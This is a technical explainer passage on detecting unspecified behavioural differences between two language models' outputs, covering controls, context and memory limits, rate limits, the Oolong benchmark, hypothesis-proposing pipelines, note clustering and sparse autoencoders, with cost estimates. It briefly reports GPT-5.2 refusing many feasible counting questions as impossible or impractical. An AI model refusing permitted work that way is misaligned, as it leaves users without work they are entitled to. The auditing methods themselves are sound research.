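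The control has to include every step of the real comparison, from the search to the final test. If the first group is always labelled "Model 1" in the real comparison, it should be in the control too. Otherwise the control won't reveal a judge's bias toward that label.

Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a control of this kind. The researchers' agent is a language model that writes its own prompts, compares the answers of two other models and reports a difference. It had at most ten turns, and in each turn it could request up to five answers per prompt from each model. The researchers instructed it to assume that the models were identical until strong evidence showed otherwise, and warned it about small samples. When the two models were identical, the agent's rate of false findings was generally low. The researchers expect to lower that rate substantially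 by having separate agents propose and test hypotheses.

The warning about small samples was needed. If all five answers from one model have some feature and all five from the other lack it, the one-sided p-value is 1 in 252. This would not remain significant after correcting for more than 12 candidate features, and an agent reading ten full answers could easily consider more than that, so the agent has to find the same difference again in new answers.

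A control also needs enough runs. Google DeepMind ran its agent 50 times. By the rule of three, if 50 control runs produced no false findings, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 6% per run. A procedure that never reports anything would pass the control, so the procedure being tested also has to find a planted difference.

Work by Pope and colleagues shows why a search needs a separate test even when a language model reads the outputs. They compared a Llama 2 model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter. A language model read samples of their responses on 135 topics, mostly about personality and values, and proposed a difference for every topic. None of the 135 hypotheses passed the test in any of three runs, although each test used 400 judgments. The two models did differ, so this was not a true same-model control. When the prompts were unfinished sentences about people,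 professions and beliefs, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed, and they described a model that more often left blanks or got facts wrong.

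## How many outputs a language model can read at once, and how well

The simplest way to search for an unnamed difference is to paste both groups of outputs into one prompt and ask a language model how they differ. This takes one request and no programming, and the model can pick up changes in tone or argument as well as wording. Hedderich and colleagues tested this method with three models by planting a difference between groups of up to 200 texts. No model found the difference in groups of 50 or more full texts, and most requests of that size failed before the model could answer.

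### The doctor stories

To plant the difference, they asked Llama-2-7b-chat for 750 short stories about a day in the life of a Dr. Li and kept the 426 in which the doctor was a man. A program then changed the pronouns in some of the stories from male to female, leaving 50% of the doctors male in one group and 80% in the other. The groups otherwise differed only by decoding variation.

The prompt was a request for "words or phrases that are systematically different" between the groups, followed by all the stories in one group and then all the stories in the other. An answer counted as a success if it named at least one gendered pronoun. The models were GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

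| Model, given full stories | 10 per group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Missed | Missed | Missed | No result | No result |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Found | Missed | No result | No result | No result |
| GPT-4o | Found | No result | No result | No result | No result |

The two successes came from groups too small to establish the difference. Confirming a named difference between 50% and 80% with 80% power takes about 36 outputs per group. With ten stories per group, five male doctors against eight gives a p-value of 0.35 on Fisher's test. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that names pronouns as the difference on that evidence made a lucky guess or a reasonable one, because it did not include a pair of groups with equal shares of male doctors.

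### Why the larger requests failed

The stories averaged 443 tokens, so each additional story per group adds 886 tokens to the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B failed because the prompt exceeded its *context window*, the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, which is 131,072 for Llama 3.1. A hundred stories per group come to about 88,600 tokens, which fit, but 150 per group come to about 132,900, slightly over the limit.

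The close match is partly luck. Hedderich and colleagues counted tokens with spaCy, a program that splits text into words and punctuation marks, and Llama splits text somewhat differently. The stories also ranged from 185 to 3,682 tokens, so the total depended on which stories were in the groups.

GPT-4o has a context window of 128,000 tokens, enough for about 144 stories per group, but it returned an error with 50 per group (44,300 tokens) because that exceeded the *rate limit*, a provider's cap on the requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. Ten stories per group (8,860 tokens) stayed within the limit.

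### The key-value cache

Llama 3.1 70B has the same context window as the 8B model, but it ran out of memory at 100 stories per group. For every token it reads, a language model computes two lists of numbers in each of its layers, called a *key* and a *value*. To generate the next token, it compares the current position with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the result determines how much weight each token's value gets. Computing all the keys and values again for every new token would be very slow, so the software stores them in memory. This store is the *key-value cache*, and it grows with each token:

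$$\text{bytes per token} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the formula gives

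$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 0.33 MB per token. A hundred stories per group therefore need a cache of about 29 GB, on top of the model's *weights*, as its stored parameters are called.

Hedderich and colleagues used a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. At 16 bits, the model's weights alone would take about 141 GB, so the researchers must have stored them at lower precision or kept some of them outside the GPU. They do not state the precision. At 4 bits, the weights would take about 35 GB. Together with the cache, that would leave roughly 16 GB for the rest of the computation, which can easily run out. Some software computes next-token scores at every position in the prompt, although it needs only those at the last position. With Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the scores for 88,600 positions would take another 23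 GB.

The 8B model has 32 layers and needs only 0.13 MB of cache per token. A full window would take about 17 GB of cache on top of 16 GB for the weights, so the model reached the end of its window before it ran out of memory.

Newer models need less memory per token, and *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes several of their designs. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, some layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing. In Qwen 3 Coder Next, three out of four layers use a fixed-size memory instead of a cache. Engineers can also store the cached numbers at 8 bits, which halves the cache.

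Long inputs remain expensive to serve, because the model must process more earlier text for each token it generates, and each long request takes up memory that could hold several short ones. Belcak and colleagues measured how much text three large open models could generate on the same hardware with different maximum context lengths. With a maximum of 256,000 tokens, each generated token cost 3.6 times as much as with a maximum of 16,000 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The first two models each needed sixteen high-end GPUs.

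### How rate limits turn a sample size into hours

A request larger than the tokens-per-minute limit fails however long the customer waits. If the requests are small enough to send, the limit sets a minimum time:

$$\text{minutes} \ge \frac{\text{total tokens}}{\text{tokens allowed per minute}}$$

Two groups of 10,000 outputs, at 443 tokens per output, contain 8.86 million tokens. The errors in the GPT-4o experiment suggest that the account's limit was between 8,860 and 44,300 tokens per minute. At those rates, reading everything once would take 3.3 to 17 hours. The 55,000 judgments needed to test 135 hypotheses would take at least nine hours, even if each judgment involved only one output and no instructions.

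These limits have risen sharply. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison listed the top published limits as 2 million input tokens per minute at Anthropic, 8 million for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 40 million for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives limits of 1 million, 4 million and 40 million tokens per minute for that model, depending mostly on how much the customer has spent. Even at the lowest of these limits, reading 8.86 million tokens takes about nine minutes.

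However, those figures may not apply to requests that fill most of the context window. OpenAI sets a separate rate limit for long requests to some models, and customers have to look it up in their accounts. It also offers half-price batch processing for customers who can wait, but limits how many tokens they can have in the queue. At the lowest tier, the queue for GPT-6 Astra holds 3 million tokens, so a customer would have to submit 10,000 outputs per group in three lots, waiting for each to finish before submitting the next.

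### The same sums for current models

The largest context windows hold about a million tokens. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's November 2026 model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. TensorFeed's *Claude Fable 5* gives 1 million for the Anthropic model released in June, and Belcak and colleagues give the same figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens for the current version of Claude Fable, the same as the base price of GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI doubles the input price for the whole of any request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

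| | 500 outputs per group | 10,000 outputs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to read | 443,000 | 8.86 million |
| Fewest requests to GPT-6.2 Astra | 1 | 10 |
| Input cost, GPT-6.2 Astra | $7.09 | $142 |
| Input cost, Claude Fable 5.2 | $3.54 | $71 |
| Shortest time at 1 million tokens per minute | Under a minute | 9 minutes |

The persona experiment's 500 outputs per group would now fit in a single request if they were as long as the doctor stories. Reading them also costs less than generating them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price of $40 per million tokens, generating the two groups of 500 would cost about $18, and the two groups of 10,000 about $354.

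Further questions about the same texts cost even less, because providers can keep the key-value cache between requests. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read from this cache, so a second question about the 500 outputs per group would cost about 9 cents for that text. The discount applies only if the prompt begins with exactly the same text, so a researcher who shuffles the outputs to check that their order did not affect the answer pays the full price again.

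The size of the input also limits how rare a behaviour the model could notice. The table assumes 443 tokens per output and a behaviour that only one group shows. The last column gives the lowest rate at which the behaviour has an 80% chance of appearing at least three times, which might be enough for a careful reader to notice it.

| Input | Outputs per group | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens (GPT-4o's window) | 144 | 3.0% |
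| 272,000 tokens (GPT-6.2 Astra without the surcharge) | 306 | 1.4% |
| 922,000 tokens (GPT-6.2 Astra's maximum) | 1,040 | 0.4% |

To see three instances of a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of outputs, the model would need about 4,300 outputs per group, or 3.8 million tokens. That is about four times what GPT-6.2 Astra can read in one request.

### When the text fits but the model misses the difference

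To test larger groups, Hedderich and colleagues cut each doctor story to its first two sentences. All the requests then went through, but the models still missed the difference in the largest groups.

| Model, given two sentences per story | 10 per group | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Missed | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
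| GPT-4o | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |

A statistical test detects a difference more reliably with more data. If 100 of 200 doctors are male in one group and 160 of 200 in the other, the p-value is below one in a billion. Yet all three models found the difference with 50 stories per group and missed it with 200, where there was more evidence. Programs that count words found it at both sizes.

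The size of the context window doesn't explain these failures. If each two-sentence story is about 50 tokens, two groups of 150 stories make a prompt of 15,000 tokens, about an eighth of GPT-4o's window.

Each cell records only one attempt, and a second might have gone differently, so the results can't show exactly where each model fails. The successes are also open to doubt, because a model that mentions pronouns whenever it reads stories about male and female doctors would score well on this test without comparing the groups. With 100 shortened stories per group, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B named pronouns even when the shares of male doctors were 50% and 60%, a difference with a p-value of about 20%.

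Cutting the texts also loses information. It worked here because the pronouns appear throughout the story, but it would hide a difference in how the stories end. Hedderich and colleagues therefore left the language models out of their two other benchmarks, where the differences could be anywhere in the text.

### Oolong

The three models in that experiment date from 2024. The Oolong benchmark tests newer models on the similar skill of reading many short items, classifying each one and combining the results. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues published it in *OOLONG* in November 2025 and have since added newer models to it.

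The synthetic half of the benchmark draws on ten existing sets of short texts, such as news headlines and app reviews. The prompt lists each text with a date and a user number but leaves out its category. The model must answer questions such as which category is most common, how many texts from certain users belong to a category, or whether a category became more frequent after a given date. To keep the classification easy, the researchers removed any text that two weaker models both misclassified.

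Inputs range from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length. At 128,000 tokens, the model has to keep track of about 1,400 headlines. Most questions have a single correct answer, but a numerical answer off by $d$ earns $0.75^d$ points.

| Average score (%) | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
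| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3 | 64.3 | 53.5 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 35.3 | 23.1 |

Of the 15 models with a score at 128,000 tokens, only Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 50%. Nearly all of them accept at least 200,000 tokens, so the input was well within their context windows.

The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the cast plays Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, so there are reliable answers to questions such as how many rolls an episode contained. An episode averages 55,000 tokens. GPT-5 scored 59% on single episodes and 37% on three episodes together, while Gemini 3 Pro's score fell less, from 65% to 54%.

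### Labelling is not the main difficulty

A model could fail at Oolong because it misclassifies the items or because it loses track of them. To separate these causes, Bertsch and colleagues ran four models on an easier version that printed the correct category next to each item, so the models only had to find the relevant items and add them up. Their scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. If small labelling errors had been accumulating, the gains would have been consistently larger for long inputs, but they were not.

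So a model that can reliably tell whether one output answers for the reader may still fail to report how many of 1,000 do. Labelling each output in a separate request and adding up the labels with a program avoids this.

Some of the low scores come from questions that models never answered. Many current models reason at length before they reply, and on Oolong they often tried to label every item in turn. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit this way on 64% of the synthetic questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. DeepSeek R1 scored about 13% at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and more than half of the reasoning texts the researchers checked contained no answer.

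GPT-5.2 often refused instead, describing the task as impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right. The older GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, which gave it a higher total score. For someone comparing two groups of outputs, a refusal is less harmful than a confident wrong count, because they know the counting still has to be done.

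More reasoning does not reliably help models with long inputs. Bertsch and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano at low and high reasoning effort, and the high setting helped only on shorter inputs. Beyond 64,000 tokens the two settings performed about the same, perhaps because the model no longer had enough room to write out a label for every item.

### What has improved

At 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 62%, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the newer model finished more of its answers. Small models have improved too. At 64,000 tokens, Gemma 4 31B scored 53%, compared with 45% for OpenAI's o3 and 24% for Llama 3 8B. Belcak and colleagues ran a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B on a desktop with 128 GB of memory, so a researcher no longer needs a data centre to get results at that level.

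The latest models with published Oolong scores are Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 4. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are considerably more capable in general and may do much better. But GPT-5.2 scored far below GPT-5 on Oolong, even though it did very well on another long-input test, in which models retrieve one of several similar passages. A larger context window or a better retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine information from a thousand texts.

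In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) reports similar results from a separate benchmark, which generated business documents such as leases from a database so that a program could check every answer. Across 33 models, questions that combined several documents were much harder than questions about one. The best models answered over 80% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents, but their accuracy dropped significantly at longer lengths. At 443 tokens per output, 32,000 tokens hold only 36 outputs per group, just enough to confirm a difference as large as 50% versus 80%.

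### Reading selectively

A model can answer questions about a long text without reading all of it. Belcak and colleagues stored long documents as files and let the model search them with ordinary command-line tools, keeping at most about 50,000 tokens in its context at once. Across seven benchmarks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 1 to 31 percentage points compared with pasting in the full input, and changed Claude Opus 4.5's by −0.4 to +40 points. Opus 4.5 probably gained partly because several of the inputs were longer than its 200,000-token window.

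Most of those questions depended on a small part of the text. As the documents got longer, the models still read roughly the same amount. In a search for differences between two groups, by contrast, every output is evidence about the rates.

Selective reading did worse than reading the whole text when the answer was spread through it. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool and up to five steps to answer questions about the *Critical Role* transcripts. It scored lower than when it read the whole text, by 16 points on one episode and 18 points on two. A newer model with better tools might close that gap, but it would still need the right search terms.

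*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding one relevant passage from finding all of them. Ordinary search systems pass a fixed number of top-ranked passages to the model. If 41 outputs answer for the reader but the system passes on only 20, the model can count at most 20. The paper's benchmark of 362 questions includes cases in which only 0.85% of the text is relevant, a share comparable to that of a rare behaviour. A system that filtered the text repeatedly, and could restore passages it had discarded, found up to five times as much relevant evidence as standard search systems.

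### From counting to noticing

Finding an unnamed difference between two groups is harder than any of these tests in one respect, because the tests' questions name the property to look for. A model that reads 1,000 persona outputs has to identify the property "answers for the reader" without being told to look for it, while most of the text is about gender and tradition. If the outputs are as long as the doctor stories and the telltale phrase is about ten tokens long, its 41 appearances make up roughly 0.1% of the input.

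The task is easier in another respect, because an approximate count is often enough. If one group has 100 male doctors and the other has 160, a model that counts 110 and 150 would still correctly report that the second group has more. Oolong would score each count at about 0.06 out of 1.

Scores on other tasks are therefore only a rough guide, but anyone who plans to paste two groups of outputs into a prompt can test the model directly. Besides running a same-model control, they can plant a change in a known share of one group, as Hedderich and colleagues did with the pronouns. Repeating this several times at each of several group sizes shows the size at which the model stops finding the change.

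## Dividing the reading among many model calls

A model that loses count across a thousand outputs can usually still tell whether a single output has a particular trait, such as answering for the reader. Most recent systems for finding differences that no one has specified in advance therefore never show a model both groups in full. One model reads a small batch of outputs and writes hypotheses about how the two groups differ. A judge then checks each hypothesis on many outputs, one or two at a time, and a program adds up the results. Each request stays well within the context window, so a larger sample only requires more requests.

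The checking stage is ordinary counting, which works for rare behaviours if the sample is large enough. The proposing stage is the weak point, because the judge can only check differences proposed in an earlier request.

### From five texts per group

This design was first used to work around a very small context window. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues used GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, so each prompt held five texts from each group. They built 30 prompts from different texts and drew two completions from each, which gave 60 hypotheses. A second model checked every hypothesis on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, and the system reported the five that scored highest in this check.

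The researchers tested the system on 54 pairs of text groups that people had already described. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters came close to the human description in 7% of cases without the check and 31% with it. Training the model to propose hypotheses raised the share to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, applied the method to groups that averaged 17,000 texts. They kept making new prompts from different samples until they had 60 hypotheses, and reserved half of each group for the final evaluation. This let the model read more of the texts, but a difference still had to be visible within a single prompt. In their artificial test problems, the planted topic appeared in at least 60% of a group's texts, so almost any small sample would include it.

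### What a batch of twenty contains

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of one source's outputs and never in the other's. The probability that a batch of 20 outputs from the first source contains at least one instance is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

The probability that a batch of twenty outputs contains two or more instances is only 1.7%. A batch usually contains at most one, and several of the other outputs will be odd in other ways. The table gives the chance that a batch contains at least two instances, the fewest that could suggest a pattern.

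| Outputs in the batch from one group | Rate of 8.2% | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 50% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 26% | 0.5% |

Reading more batches hardly helps, because each request starts afresh. With 10,000 outputs per group, the 500 batches would contain about 100 instances of the 1% behaviour. About 83 batches would contain exactly one instance and eight would contain two or more. A hundred instances in one group and none in the other is overwhelming evidence, but each request contains almost none of it.

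A researcher could tell the model to propose every oddity it sees, even if it appears only once. At ten proposals per batch, 500 batches would produce 5,000 hypotheses. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 tests, a behaviour needs 17 instances in one group against none in the other. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of 1%, that takes about 2,030 outputs per group. Testing every hypothesis on both groups would require about 20 million judgments.

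The persona that answered for the reader is much easier to detect. At a rate of 8.2%, a batch of 20 contains three or more instances 22% of the time, so five or six of the 25 batches in a sample of 500 would probably contain that many.

### Twenty pairs at a time

Pope and colleagues built their system around batches of this size. They sorted prompts by topic. For each topic, GPT-5 read 20 responses from each model and described the main difference in content in at most 100 words. A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next, then read held-out responses one at a time, without being told which model had written them. It scored each response from 0 to 100 for how well the response fitted the description of one model rather than the other. The researchers tested whether scores differed between the two models' responses, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

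Each hypothesis cost about $0.09, including its 120 to 400 judgments. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs, for three kinds of change to a model.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Unfinished sentences (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation: training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
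| Knowledge editing: altering ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning: training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Nobody would have predicted some of the findings. After the ten edits, the model often described entertainers as political figures and connected them with Albania or the Soviet Union. One of the edits had inserted Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the answer to a question about where someone had lived. A standard personality test that records only "yes" or "no" answers showed almost no change.

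The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the judge. When Pope and colleagues replaced Qwen3-Next with a small Gemini model, the average number fell from 29 to 14 for knowledge editing but barely changed for distillation.

Sorting prompts by topic can make a rare behaviour common within one topic. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts mentioned a medicine, and the model gave odd advice in 20% of its replies to them. A random batch of 20 replies would seldom contain any odd advice. If the medicine prompts formed their own topic, a batch of 20 from that topic would contain three or more instances 79% of the time. Sorting doesn't help when the trigger is spread across many topics or when the behaviour appears at random.

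The scoring is a further obstacle. Pope and colleagues measure success by the *AUC*, the probability that a random output from one model scores higher than a random output from the other, with 50% meaning no difference. Suppose a behaviour occurs at rate $p$ in one model and never in the other, and the judge always gives it the top score. If the scores of all other outputs vary in the same way for both models, then

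$$\mathrm{AUC} = p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2}$$

A rate of 8.2% gives an AUC of only 0.541. The lowest AUC that passed in the unlearning experiment, with 400 judgments per hypothesis, was about 0.57, which corresponds to a rate of about 14%. By the paper's planning formula, confirming a 1% behaviour would take over 80,000 judgments, even without a correction for multiple hypotheses. If the judge instead gave a correct yes or no for each output, about 1,340 judgments would be enough, because ordinary outputs would no longer add noise.

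Pope and colleagues acknowledge that "rare or adversarial failure modes may be missed" because their system examines typical outputs. The system recovered all 36 personas they had planted in a Gemini model through prompt instructions, but those instructions applied to every response.

A rare behaviour can also pass the test without separate evidence if its hypothesis includes other differences. Hypotheses often combine several, since a longer description gives the judge more to go on. One says that the original model in the distillation experiment adds narrative asides, contradicts itself and "occasionally endorses problematic statements". The asides and contradictions could be enough for the whole hypothesis to pass, so anyone interested in the problematic statements would have to test for them separately. Zhong and colleagues avoided such combinations in 2022 by cutting off each hypothesis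 at the first comma or full stop.

### Writing notes on every pair

Another approach is to have a model compare the outputs pair by pair and note every difference, then group similar notes from the whole sample. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of one model's outputs, 1,000 pairs should contain about ten instances. Each request includes at most one of them, but if the model notes each one, the notes will form a group of about ten.

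Kempf and colleagues used this method on responses to 1,000 prompts. It works in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads one prompt with both models' responses and lists the differences, stating which response shows each one more strongly.
2. A program replaces the names of the models with a placeholder and converts each note into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then groups notes whose embeddings are close together.
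3. Gemini reads the notes in each cluster and summarises them in one hypothesis.
4. A program counts which model the notes refer to. It discards the cluster unless at least 65% refer to the same one.

The placeholder puts "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" in the same cluster. If wordiness varies only by chance, the notes should divide about equally between the models, and the program should discard them. This works well for large clusters. With 100 independent notes and no real difference, at least 65% would point to the same model only about once in 280 times. With ten notes, this would happen 34% of the time, so small clusters, where rare behaviours end up, still need a separate test.

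The way the notes are combined can also hide a rare behaviour. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used two versions of this method as baselines. In one, a model summarised the notes from 100 prompts at a time, because all the notes together could exceed its context window. A behaviour with a rate of 1% has only a 26% chance of appearing at least twice in such a batch, so summarising in batches brings back the problem with small batches. In the other version, a program always sorted the notes into ten clusters, which forces rare notes into clusters about something else. Kempf and colleagues used a clustering program that does not fix the number of clusters in advance.

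The model may still fail to write the note. Two responses to one prompt usually differ in length, structure, examples and tone, so the model may leave out a phrase like "you believe that". If it notes only a third of the instances, a 1% behaviour produces about three notes in 1,000 pairs, probably too few to form a cluster. *VibeCheck* (2024), the method that Kempf and colleagues adapted, reads far fewer pairs. By default, it takes 20 examples in each of three rounds and shows them to the model five at a time. A 1% behaviour has only a 45% chance of appearing in those 60 examples.

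### Sparse autoencoders

Kempf and colleagues compared their method with one that doesn't ask a model to write notes. As a language model reads, it represents each token internally as a list of several thousand numbers, which mean little to a person. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every number is zero. For a token's list $x$, it calculates

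$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ is as close as possible to $x$ while most of $a$ stays zero. Each position in $a$ is called a *feature*, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a mention of dogs or informal slang.

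Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the outputs through Llama, so the method works on text from any model, including commercial ones. For each feature, a program calculates the share of outputs in each group that activate it and subtracts one share from the other. A language model then describes what activates each of the features with the largest differences, up to 200 of them, and summarises them as hypotheses.

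In effect, the SAE checks every output for tens of thousands of properties at once, and two instances of a property don't need to land in the same batch. Comparing two sources took roughly half as many tokens as the note-writing baselines. Comparing one model with nine others took an eighth to a seventh as many, because the program could reuse the feature counts.

Jiang and colleagues set a minimum gap of 3 percentage points. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of one group and none of the other can never reach that gap, even if one feature matches it perfectly, however large the sample. With 1,000 outputs per group, a lower threshold would gain little, because a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 features already requires a feature to appear in at least 21 outputs (2.1%) from one group if it appears in none from the other. With 10,000 outputs per group, 21 outputs are only 0.21%, so a larger search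 should lower the threshold.

The method can also find only properties for which the SAE has a feature. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no description, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that built the SAE, had removed many of the features related to harm. An auditor looking for harmful behaviour would miss the properties that the removed features represented.

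Some methods also compare the two models' token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) trained an SAE on about 80 million words of existing text, together with the probability that each model assigned to every word. It finds contexts in which one model predicts the text better, such as archaic spelling, but doesn't measure how often either model would write that way. Kempf and colleagues looked for the tokens on which two Gemini versions differed most and found mainly formatting, such as whether a formula had one or two dollar signs around it.

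### How notes and features compare

To compare the two methods, Kempf and colleagues showed a judge both responses to each of 500 held-out prompts, in random order. For each hypothesis, the judge chose the response that it fitted better, or said that it fitted neither. The *frequency* of a hypothesis is the share of pairs in which the judge chose a response, and its *accuracy* is the share of those choices that matched the model the hypothesis predicted.

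Earlier work combined the two in one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

This makes a rare but consistent difference look no better than a common, weak one. A hypothesis with a frequency of 10% and an accuracy of 100% scores 0.1, and so does one with a frequency of 100% and an accuracy of 55%. With 500 pairs, the first applies to 50 and is right on all of them, which has less than a one in a thousand trillion probability of happening by chance. The second applies to all 500 and is right on 275, which has a one-sided p-value of about 1.4%.

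The hypothesis that the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. At that rate, the 1,000 prompts used for the search would have contained about 34 instances, but a batch of 20 pairs would have contained three or more only 3% of the time. Writing notes on every pair can gather instances that are scattered like this.

The SAE method also found the harmful advice, but described it as "counter-intuitive, potentially harmful" or contrary to common practice, and often overconfident. This broader description had a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%. A behaviour's measured rate can therefore differ fivefold depending on how a hypothesis describes it, which matters when a researcher uses that rate to plan the next sample.

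Only the notes showed that the trained model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method looks for features that activate somewhere in a text, and a text's length doesn't necessarily activate any particular feature.

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of its successor. Both methods showed that the preview used more tables, a change Google had not announced. A simple text search confirmed that the share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview. The notes led to a hypothesis about organising information in tables, while the SAE method showed more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that mark a table. The SAE method was better at detecting a rise in mathematical notation, from 5.2% to 11.1% of responses.

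The methods were about equally accurate on the two specially trained models, averaging above 87%. On the two Gemini versions, which differed less, the average fell to 63% for notes and 72% for the SAE method. None of the examples that Kempf and colleagues list has a frequency below 3.4%. They scored only the hypotheses that the methods produced, so the study can't show how many rarer differences the methods missed. Both methods also missed the Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender, which hardly appeared in the outputs.

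### The cost of 10,000 outputs per group

Suppose a researcher has one output from each of two models for each of 10,000 prompts, and uses half the prompts to search and half to test. The outputs average 443 tokens, like the doctor stories. Writing notes on a pair takes about 1,200 input tokens, including instructions, and 300 output tokens. The clusters produce 100 hypotheses, and the judge checks each one on all 10,000 test outputs.

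The table compares two sets of prices. The cheap model costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.80 per million output tokens, which is what Pope and colleagues paid for their judge. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output.

| Step | Requests | Input tokens | Cheap model | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write notes on 5,000 pairs | 5,000 | 6 million | $2 | $108 |
| Summarise 100 clusters | 100 | 0.2 million | $0.03 | $2 |
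| Test 100 hypotheses, one per request | 1 million | 600 million | $65 | $5,040 |
| Test 100 hypotheses, ten per request | 100,000 | 100 million | $15 | $1,040 |

Testing accounts for nearly all the cost of a run with one model, because the judge reads each output once for every hypothesis. It makes sense to pay for a strong model to write the notes, since a behaviour missed there can't be recovered later, and to use a cheap model as the judge. With one hypothesis per request, that combination costs about $175, about half as much as generating the outputs with GPT-6.2 Astra. Kempf and colleagues tested up to ten hypotheses per request, which avoids most of the repeated reading, but a researcher should first check that the judge is as accurate with ten hypotheses as with one.

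Rate limits can matter more than price. The single-hypothesis tests use 600 million tokens, which would take ten hours to process at a limit of 1 million tokens per minute, or 15 minutes at 40 million per minute.

With a perfect judge and a Bonferroni correction for 100 hypotheses, 5,000 test outputs per group give an 80% chance of confirming a behaviour that occurs in 0.27% of one group's outputs and none of the other's. The search half would contain about 14 instances of the behaviour. Batches of 20 would be cheaper, costing about $23 for 250 hypotheses at Pope and colleagues' average, but each would have only about a 0.1% chance of containing two instances.

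### Differences that no single output shows

Some differences appear only across a group of outputs. Suppose one model writes stories with many different plots and another keeps returning to the same five. Each story may be ordinary, so a judge that reads one story at a time, or compares two side by side, wouldn't detect the repetition. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues prevented GPT-3 from making statements about a whole group because their checking model could only assess individual texts.

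Combinations of properties are also easy to lose. One model might use slang only when it writes about baseball, while the other uses the same amount of slang spread across all topics. Separate notes about slang and baseball would show no difference between the models. A program can find this difference if it records which properties occur together in each output.

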